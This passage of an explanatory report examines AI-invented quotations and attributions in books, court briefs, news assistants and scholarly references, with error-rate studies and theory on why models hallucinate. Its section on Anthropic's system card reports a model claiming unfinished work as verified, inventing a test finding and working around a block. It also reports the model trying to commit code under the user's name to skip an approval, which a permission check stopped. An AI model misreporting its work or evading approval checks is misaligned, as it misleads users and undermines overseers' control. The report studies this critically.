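The same newspaper exposed the false quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's sense of reality. In May 2026, five days after the book came out, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the Times, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Because the book did not name the researcher, nobody could have come forward to deny the quotation. The story was on the front page two days after Mullin asked about it.

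In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) gives his account of the 26 faulty quotations in his book. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgments. The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged its citations. They caught the obvious inventions, such as false DOIs and web addresses that led nowhere, but errors that "read cleanly" survived. One was a remark attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, which she had never made. Rosenbaum replaced it for the new edition and confirmed the new wording with her by text message.

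He believes that the AI "fixed" some of the quotations when he used it during editing. If so, these errors arose differently from Edwards's, because the quotations would have been correct in the early manuscript and altered later. An editor who checked a quotation in the second round would have had no reason to check it again in the fourth, which would partly explain how so much editing missed so many errors. Successive versions of the manuscript could confirm his account, because a genuine quotation would appear in one and an altered one in the next. Without them, the account is unconfirmed, and it reflects better on an author than failing to look the quotations up.

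Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and his essay quotes the answer with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The credit correctly identifies the source, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the chatbot's answer for a statement by the company.

### Experts who do not exist

Swisher, as a real person, could say that a quotation was false, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had to deal with false quotations from people who don't exist. Richman (2026), in *'News' Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*, lists five whom a site called News-USA Today quoted as EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. In the headline, Richman attributes the quotations to hallucination, which is an inference from the articles and not an admission by whoever produced them.

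These are still fabricated attributions, because the EFF is real and a reader would take its experts' remarks as its own position. But reviewers can't do the usual check of asking the speaker, and a web search for a name as common as Sarah Chen will turn up many real people. It makes more sense to look for the name on the EFF's staff page or call its press office.

A briefing could easily contain the same error. Suppose the bus-lane slide had quoted "a spokesperson for the bus operator" as saying that the lane would cut delays, when the operator's email contained only a timetable. The quotation would be invented, but no individual would see their own name on the slide and complain, so the company would have to notice the error.

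### Words credited to judges

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, which they often quote. When a quotation is false, a judge can discover this by checking the cited decision, and then records the finding in a public ruling. The evidence from the courts is therefore firmer than most evidence from journalism.

Sylvia Noland sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commission. She lost without a trial and appealed. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in her opening brief were fabricated, though most of the cited decisions exist. The brief quoted the court in *Heckert v. MacDonald* as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision.

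Another of the quotations was invented, and it supported Noland on a point where the real law was unhelpful to her. The property owners had asked the trial court for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. The court refused because the owners had filed the request too close to its hearing date, and they asked again. Noland's brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as holding that a party may not make a second request on the same issues without new facts, even when the first failed "on procedural grounds". The real *Schimmel* does not mention summary judgment. *Le Francois v. Goel*, a real California Supreme Court decision, weakened her argument because it lets a trial court reconsider such a question on its own authority.

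Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the court that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, and filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. He said he had not known that AI could invent legal sources. The judges believed him, but noted that the press had covered the problem for years and that the state bar had issued guidance in November 2023. They fined him $10,000 but awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers for the fabrications, partly because those lawyers apparently hadn't noticed them until the court raised the matter.

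In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok and says the tools "amplified each other's fabrications". Mixon is a managing attorney at the same court, but the ruling supports only the weaker claim that 21 false quotations remained after the second round of AI checks. The ruling doesn't record what Mostafavi asked the tools to look for, or whether they had the cited decisions to check the quotations against.

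In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, a Delaware case from April 2025, a motion attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to the decision *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. The judge could not find it in *Deutsch*, which concerned an arrest warrant for contempt, so he or she searched other decisions, in Delaware and elsewhere, and did not find it there either. The second search could have shown that the quotation was real but misattributed, an error the lawyers could have corrected by changing the name of the case.

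### Removing the quotation marks

*Leiske v. Kidd*, another Delaware case, involved an attempt to repair a false quotation without going back to the source. In a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, their opponents pointed out that it contained invented citations and quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief, and filed a corrected version.

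In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge, Will (2026), wrote that the correction had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The new version still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people, such as company directors, who must act in someone else's interest) "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

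A writer who quotes a source claims both that the source used those words and that it expressed that view. Deleting the quotation marks withdraws only the first claim. In *Leiske* the second claim was also false, so the corrected brief still misinformed the court about what *Perconti* had decided.

Turning an invented quotation into a paraphrase also makes the error harder to find. A reviewer can search the decision for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it is missing. A paraphrase has no fixed wording to search for, so the reviewer has to read and understand the decision. If the town's officer paraphrased the sentence invented for Tom Hale, the slide would read "Tom Hale believes the lane will kill the high street". A search for exact quotations would not catch the error, and Hale would still appear as an opponent of a lane that he supports on one condition.

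Sometimes removing the quotation marks is enough. If an AI tool had reworded Hale's letter as "I'm in favour, provided vans can load before ten" and presented that as a quote, the officer could delete the marks and the paraphrase would be fair. The same fix might have worked for the Ars Technica sentences, if ChatGPT's paraphrase was accurate. But the officer has to open Hale's letter to know which kind of error is on the slide, and can then just as easily copy what he wrote.

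Other writers have offered the same defence. The day after his correction, Rollo told the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* was real, but it did not support the arguments. Mostafavi asked to correct his briefs instead of paying a fine, saying that his legal arguments were sound regardless of the citations. The California Court of Appeal refused and held that the arguments were "wholly without merit". When Vandermeersch wrote that his quotations should have been paraphrases, Columbia Journalism Review replied that the words "could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist".

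The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won the fee dispute even though their brief misrepresented a decision. Will still kept the question of the false citations open, and settled it in November. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Rollo had to pay $2,500 himself. He had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that his firm was testing, to help draft and condense the arguments. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, but Rollo filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. The firm escaped a penalty because it already had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and had trained more than 200 employees.

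### How far to trust the explanations

Edwards blamed illness and haste, and there is no reason to doubt that both played a part. But haste can't fully explain errors of this kind, because Rosenbaum's book spent 15 months in editing. More often, somebody relied on a check that another person or program was supposed to have made. Orland relied on Edwards, Rollo on a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and Mostafavi on more AI.

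Ignorance of the problem explains even less. Mostafavi said he had never heard of AI inventing sources, but Edwards reported on AI for a living, Vandermeersch had repeatedly warned colleagues about this mistake, and Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Cases like these are more likely to reach the news, because an AI reporter with invented quotations makes a better story than an unknown blogger with the same fault. They therefore don't show that experts are more careless than other people.

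People are less likely to discover false quotations attributed to them than the Shambaugh case suggests. Shambaugh spotted the false quotations himself, and Ars readers noticed them too. But the *Columbia Journalism Review* writer heard about the newsletter from van den Bos, and Mullin questioned the words credited to Swisher. In the court cases, the opposing side or the judge hearing the case found the errors, and none of the rulings mentions a complaint from a judge whose words a lawyer had invented. The people quoted can still confirm, when asked, that they never said the words.

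All of these writers had a reason to present their mistakes as honest ones, since mixing up notes is less damaging to admit than letting a machine write the text. An outsider with only the published text can seldom tell which happened, but court proceedings can reveal more. In July Will ordered Rollo to file a sworn timeline showing who had typed the prompts, how the output got into the brief and why he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false propositions. Rollo's first letter had blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. He later accepted full responsibility, Brinsa reports.

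Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who gave a false explanation for invented quotations in a document he had filed. When the court ordered the government to respond, he wrote that he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers, found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour and referred him to another unit that decides on discipline. Anyone who read only his reply to the court would have taken the errors for a clerical mistake. In the West Midlands Police case, MPs were likewise told at first that the imaginary football match came from a Google search.

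## How often it happens in tools people use

Measuring how often false attributions happen requires an error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of items checked. Individual cases cannot provide one. The rate can change a great deal depending on whether an item is an answer, a quotation or a whole paper.

### Quotations in answers about the news

In December 2024 the BBC asked the AI assistants ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. It gave them access to its website and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics reviewed 362 answers. They found significant issues in 51%, Nieman Lab reported when the results came out in February 2025. Of the quotations credited to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

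The 13% covers everything from a changed word to an invented sentence, but it leaves out false attributions that have no quotation marks. For example, Gemini wrote that the National Health Service recommends that smokers who want to quit use methods other than vaping, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to stop smoking, so this error is much like turning Tom Hale into an opponent of the bus lane.

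The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger study with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) covers 2,709 answers to 30 questions in 14 languages. The free versions of the same four assistants produced the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. The 271 journalists who judged the answers did not know which assistant had written them, and they rated an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

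The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often. The EBU's counts for the four assistants add up to 128 answers with significant quotation problems and another 291 with lesser ones, together about 40% of the answers with quotations.

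Several of the EBU's examples resemble the errors on the bus-lane slide. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included a section headed "Key Quotes". One quote was attributed to a council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find it anywhere. Another was a reworded statement by Sharon Graham, head of the Unite union, still in quotation marks. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with his economy minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair", although the article it cited named the right speaker.

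The example closest to Priya Nair's involves SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, which Gemini listed among the critics who argued that Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions. SVT told the EBU that, as a company, it had not criticised Orbán. The study has no separate count of invented positions like this one. They fall partly under a broader category, problems with separating opinion from fact, which affected 6% of answers.

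According to an EBU press release (2025), 31% of the answers in the study had serious sourcing problems, meaning "missing, misleading, or incorrect attributions". This figure includes answers with no links, so it is not the share of answers that credited the wrong source. Of Gemini's answers, 42% had no link to a specific page, and 72% had significant sourcing problems. The other three assistants together had significant sourcing problems in 18% of their answers.

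In 54% of its answers, Gemini also named a broadcaster as its source, with a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources", and then linked to a different organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suspects that the wording of the questions caused this. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini may have complied only by mentioning the name. The "Objections" heading on the town's slide template could have a similar effect.

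These rates also depend on the journalists who judged the answers. The share of answers with significant quotation problems ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 25% at another, although all tested the same four assistants. Each broadcaster had only about 120 answers per language, and fewer with quotations, so chance explains part of the gap. Differences between languages and in how strictly journalists judged probably explain more. Project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated as significant, which removes false alarms better than it finds missed errors.

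The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. Many of them normally block AI companies from their websites, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company, but they could still have judged all four harshly.

The assistants' answers in the BBC's own samples seem to have improved between the two rounds, with the share that had any significant issue falling from 51% to 37%. But the rounds differed in ways that could affect the comparison. The first used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free versions, which could hide some of the improvement. The second also probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and this could exaggerate the improvement. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could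 be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237.

The EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Repeating it regularly would help, because the products change quickly. ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its results.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

The news assistants had to find their own sources on the web, while the assistant in the bus-lane example had three documents to summarise. A podcast tool that The Washington Post released in December 2025 is closer to the bus-lane example in that respect, because it turned the paper's journalism into personalised audio scripts. The Post advertised it as a way for users to "shape their own briefing".

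Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reported for Semafor that staff had found misattributed and invented quotations in the podcasts within 48 hours. Some scripts also presented a source's words as the newspaper's own position, a fault SVT also complained about.

The Post tested the tool before releasing it, with newsroom testers judging whether each script was publishable. In three rounds of internal tests, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed, according to Tani (2025) in *‘Iterate through’*. The internal review concluded that small changes to the tool's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended releasing it, with a label warning users about errors. A spokesperson later pointed out that the podcast was a beta version.

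The failure rate is very high, but it doesn't show how often the tool invented quotations. Testers were told to fail any script they were unsure about, which makes sense for listing every possible problem but raises the rate. A script with one biased phrase also counted the same as one with three false quotations. Semafor's reports don't name the model or give the number of scripts, so nobody outside the Post can tell whether the gap between 68% and 84% is meaningful.

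### References in published research

The audits of news assistants and podcasts covered uncorrected output, while *Nature*'s news team estimated how many false references still get published. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes the team's analysis, done with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software to publishers.

Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 papers, book chapters and conference papers from 2025, taking equal numbers from five large publishers in each month. Its software searched for every reference in scholarly databases and on the web, then gave each publication a risk score. The score was higher when more references were seriously faulty and when their faults more closely resembled those that AI typically produces. The company had learned what those faults look like by generating 20,000 artificial papers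 with two AI models.

*Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 publications with the highest scores by hand, following links and searching the web and the archives of the journals cited. Sixty-five had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. The references in another 22 were genuine. The journalists could not reach a conclusion about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

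Sixty-five out of about 4,000 is 1.6%. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference. Allowing only for sampling error, the number could be anywhere from about 90,000 to 140,000.

The true number is probably higher. The journalists checked only the 100 most suspicious publications, and the software had found some risk in a few hundred more. Large publishers can also afford more checking than small ones. But people made mistakes in references long before language models existed, so some of the 65 publications may contain only human errors. Grounded AI says the faults it found in 2025 differ from those it used to see. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but *Nature*'s own staff made the final judgements.

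Other counts that Naddaf and Quill collected suggest a rapid increase. Among nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences, the share with at least one potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Rates are much higher before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published work. Council briefings are rarely checked as thoroughly as journal articles, so the rate for submissions may be the better guide to what an unchecked draft contains.

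An invalid reference also doesn't always misrepresent a real person, because some of the listed authors may be invented. The analysis did not cover real papers with false findings attributed to them, like the ones in the malaria letter.

### Anthropic's review of its own model at work

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published counts from everyday work in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. A system card describes how a developer tested a model. This one includes a review of 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5, done to find examples of the model falling short of a competent human researcher.

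Claude did the screening. Anthropic gave it two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes that a competent employee would not make and that would raise colleagues' eyebrows. Anthropic then grouped the problems by type:

- In 41 of the 886 uses (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact.
- In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as finished or verified when it was not.
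- In 9 (1.0%), it worked around a block instead of stopping.
- In 4 (0.5%), it ignored an explicit instruction or a required step.
- In 3 (0.3%), it invented key details that it had never observed.

In one of the three cases with invented details, a user asked for help finding bugs in a system for storing passwords and other credentials. The model opened a test session, did nothing in it, and wrote in its report that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials. This resembles Nair's letter because the finding rested on a test that never took place. The user doubted the claim and asked about it, and the model confirmed that the session was empty.

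The count of three is probably too low. Anthropic also applied the label "fabrication" to an example from the group of 41 guesses, so the groups do not cleanly separate inventing from guessing. A screening model can also miss an invented detail that looks plausible, especially if no user questions it. And with only three cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 1%.

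Anthropic chose its published examples from engineering work, so none of them is an invented quotation or objection. One involves a different kind of false attribution, in which the model tried to record code changes under the user's name so that they would need one approval instead of two. A permission check blocked the attempt.

Anthropic did a similar review of the next version but published no counts from it. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts" and exaggerates how complete its work is. The company considers these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models.

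The September card also describes tests in which outside biology experts found that Mythos 5.1 "almost never fabricates citations" but occasionally misrepresents what earlier studies found. The tests used a variant of the model without its usual safeguards, and Anthropic gives no rate. The November version seems to have a related weakness. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that the model cites literature with only shallow relevance to the subject. If briefing tools follow the same path, invented letters will become rare before questions misreported as objections do.

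### The problem of denominators

| Source | Items counted | What counted as an error | Rate | Date of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nieman Lab, on the BBC | Quotations credited to BBC articles | Altered or absent from the article | 13% | December 2024 |
| EBU | Answers with a quotation | Significant problem with quotations | 12% | May–June 2025 |
| Tani | Podcast scripts | Not fit to publish, or doubtful | 68–84% | Before December 2025 |
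| Naddaf and Quill | Scholarly publications | At least one invalid reference | 1.6% | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Day-to-day uses of a model | Invented key details | 0.3% | Before June 2026 |

Error rates depend heavily on what is counted, so this table is not a ranking and does not show that AI tools improved from 13% to 0.3% in 18 months. In the bus-lane example, the only slide contains an error, so the error rate per slide is 100%. Three of its four claims are wrong, so the error rate per claim is 75%. Only two of the four are fabricated in the strict sense, because Ruiz's objection is a case of drift, so the fabrication rate per claim is 50%.

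The similarity between the BBC's 13% and the EBU's 12% is no evidence that the accuracy of quotations stayed the same, because the BBC counted quotations and the EBU counted answers. If 13% of quotations were wrong and the errors were independent of one another, 34% of answers with three quotations each would contain at least one wrong quotation (1 − 0.87³). The EBU's figure also leaves out minor alterations, which the BBC's may include.

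Errors are seldom independent, which makes converting one rate into another even less reliable. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to a 2026 machine learning conference and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. If both figures describe the same flags, each of those manuscripts had nine on average, and a minority of authors submitted most of the flagged references. A council could have the same pattern, with most of its invented objections coming from one officer's template.

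These figures don't measure how often briefings contain invented objections. Nobody asked the news assistants to list a plan's opponents. *Nature* counted references, which briefings often lack, and Anthropic's categories do not separate claims about people from claims about software. Applying any of the rates to a town's slides would mean assuming that a model is as likely to invent a resident's opinion as it is to invent a journal article, and there is no evidence for that.

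A study of real briefings would have to choose whether to measure the share of objections that are invented or the share of decks that contain one, and the results could differ widely. If AI assistants in two towns each add one invented objector to every slide deck, a third of the named objections are false in a town with two real objectors, but fewer than 2% are in a town with sixty. In both towns, every deck contains a false objection. An officer deciding how many names to check needs the rate per objection, while a committee deciding whether to trust a deck needs the rate per deck.

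A council could measure its own rate by collecting every AI draft from a few months, listing each named objection, and looking for a letter or minute that records it. It would need a fairly large sample, because if an officer checked 100 objections and found no invented ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

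## Why language models invent attributions

The best-known explanation for invented facts is statistical. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training pushes a language model towards plausible falsehoods even if every sentence it learns from is true. Developers can later train it to admit ignorance, but the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues refined the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when the first version came out.

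"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example of fabricated attribution. When asked in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different answer, and all three got the title and the year wrong. A reader who didn't know Kalai would have had little reason to doubt one of the invented titles, "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", because he does work on machine learning.

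### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The argument links writing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone who can see a model's probabilities can use them to classify statements, accepting those the model is fairly likely to write and rejecting the rest. If the model rarely wrote falsehoods, this classifier would rarely make mistakes. So wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model will sometimes write false ones.

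Kalai and colleagues turn this into a formula. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. It is near zero when the statements above the threshold have about the same total probability in the model as in the text.

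If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that has to name a date has no reason to favor one, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, because 364 dates are wrong. Every date falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. True and false statements each make up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

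A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know". But people do state birthdays in the training text, so this model would predict the text poorly and its δ would be large. The first stage of training, called pretraining, rewards predicting text well, so the formula describes models fresh from pretraining, before developers train them to behave as assistants. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

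### Facts that appear only once

A model's training text contains some birthdays many times, some once and some never. Kalai and colleagues use the number that appear once to estimate how much is missing, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of similar birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the text lacks. The model can only guess at those birthdays, and nearly every guess will be wrong.

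The one-off facts only serve to estimate how many facts are missing. The model may well get the one-offs themselves right.

The full result subtracts some allowances from the share of one-off statements. Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are one-offs. The allowance for the number of possible answers is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. The allowance for chance is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements, or 1.5 points here. A perfectly calibrated model would then almost certainly get at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. With only 10,000 statements and the same share of one-offs, the allowance for chance would be 90 points, and the result would not guarantee any minimum error rate. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

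This account explains invented references poorly. Authors and libraries list the same paper in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That may be right, but it is much less specific than the birthday result, and invented references were the most common error in the published cases.

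### A little-known official's views

The *Nature* version mentions town meeting notes as a likely source of one-off facts. Suppose a deputy highways officer spoke about bus lanes at one meeting, and someone asks a model what she said but gives it no documents.

The argument applies well to her exact words because she could plausibly have said millions of different sentences, so V/E is almost zero. If the training text lacks her remarks and the model quotes her anyway, the quotation will almost certainly be false.

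The formula doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate for her position. If the only possible answers are "supports" and "opposes", V and E are both 1, so the formula gives 2 × 1/2 − 1, which is zero. Kalai and colleagues' separate result for multiple-choice questions gives an error rate of at least one half when there are two options and no pattern to learn. The model would be right about her position half the time by luck, but even a correct answer would be a fabricated attribution because it had no source.

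Unlike birthdays, opinions also follow patterns. Highways officers probably favour bus lanes more often than shopkeepers do, and a model can learn this and apply it to an officer who appears nowhere in its training text. Its guesses will be right more often than chance, but the wrong ones will be harder to spot because they match what a reader would expect of a highways officer.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models with questions about named people. Some models usually declined to describe people they did not recognise, while others always produced a confident biography.

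### How scoring rewards a guess

Training after pretraining could teach every model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than declining. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

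"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the test-setter wants a model to have before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

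| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, right-or-wrong | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The 2025 version misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The *Nature* version has the correct figure. It also recommends stating the penalty in the question, as some human exams do, so that a model can adjust its answers accordingly.

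Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model marks answers out of ten, and under the marking guide an honest "I don't know" could get fewer points than a helpful answer with invented details.

The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points for each error, it would score −2.10 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.46. Both scores are lower than the zero a model would get by leaving every question blank. Neither model was told of any penalty before answering.

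For the *Nature* version, the researchers tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score.

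This is good evidence that the usual scoring would favour the wrong choice. It is weaker evidence that scoring is why today's models guess, because the researchers did not retrain any model under a different rule. GPT-5-mini abstains often, which shows that a developer can release such a model despite the incentive. Even when told of a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models without the safeguard guessed so often that they would have scored higher by not answering at all.

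### When the model works from documents

Most of this concerns recall from memory, but a briefing tool works from supplied documents. Tom Hale's letter about the bus lane was not in any training text, so the argument about one-off facts cannot explain a false sentence about it. The general formula does cover prompts that contain documents, and it implies that a model that cannot distinguish supported statements from unsupported ones will write some unsupported ones. But it doesn't explain why a model would fail to distinguish them with the letter in its input. The scoring argument applies more easily, because Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful, and the same is true when a file lacks the answer.

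One explanation that deals with documents directly is that a template requires an entry. In *Meeting summaries (AI or not)*, a blog post that draws on an article by William Gieng, Ginter (2026) argues that a prompt asking for "Decisions" makes a model infer a decision even from five minutes of vague talk. Ginter's example, a brainstorming call that produces three invented action items, is hypothetical. Belem and colleagues' test is better evidence because it showed that asking for summaries on topics absent from the documents can produce invented content.

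A heading such as "Objections" may by itself lead a model to invent objections, but this is still conjecture. A direct test would give a model the same minutes with and without the heading and count the objections. Some models may also invent answers even when they are allowed to leave a blank. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify microbes that do not exist and expressly allowed "NA" as an answer. The best model made up an entry for 0.5% of the names and the worst for 92%.

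A file can also fail to reach the model. A scanned letter may contain no text that software can extract, so the model receives an empty document and a request to summarise it. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay published by Hetzscholdt (2026) and credited to Claude, argues that models then fill the gap from the request, the filename and general knowledge. It cites an OpenAI test in which the testers removed images and then asked about them. o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and the later GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures are second-hand, from an AI-written essay, but if they are right, they demonstrate the effect for images. It is plausible that the same happens with letters and minutes, but the effect there is unmeasured.

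A partly read file may be worse, because the model has some real details to build on. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese hospital's system that never puts just part of an attachment into the model's input. If the whole text doesn't fit, the model has to open the file with other tools. The designers wanted to prevent answers that read as if the model had seen the whole document. Their precaution shows that they took the risk seriously, but not how often the error happens.

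A language model may have trouble noticing missing material because its attention mechanism compares pieces of text with one another, and an absent letter supplies no text to compare. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment called AbsenceBench, in which models did much better at finding gaps once researchers had put a visible marker in each one. The experiment shows that models are weak at finding omissions, but it is only a conjecture that this weakness helps a model to invent a letter from Priya Nair. A town could still try adding a line such as "No letter received from P. Nair".

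### From "she would object" to "she objected"

Shortening a hypothetical statement can turn it into a factual one. If a resident says she would object to a bus lane that removed the loading bays, a summary may report that she objected. Khairy, Ramnath and their colleagues recorded such changes, but the cause is less clear. Lack of space and a heading such as "Objections" may both contribute.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), researchers asked a model to sign off on a mathematical proof with a faulty step. When the model approved the proof, its report restated that step in its correct, familiar form without mentioning the change. The model also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, but they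 call this an interpretation. If models do the same with meeting minutes, they could replace a resident's unusual position with the one people like her usually hold.

### Confused speakers and invented speech

Speaker confusion is the best supported of these explanations, because researchers can trace an error from the transcript to the summary. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes software that joined one person's short remark to another's longer one. If the short remark contained the main point, the summary credited it to the wrong speaker. In *OSynth* (2026), a test with synthetic meetings, the transcript attributed a remark by a participant called Yuki to "Unknown speaker", and similar errors with names led to tasks being assigned to the wrong people.

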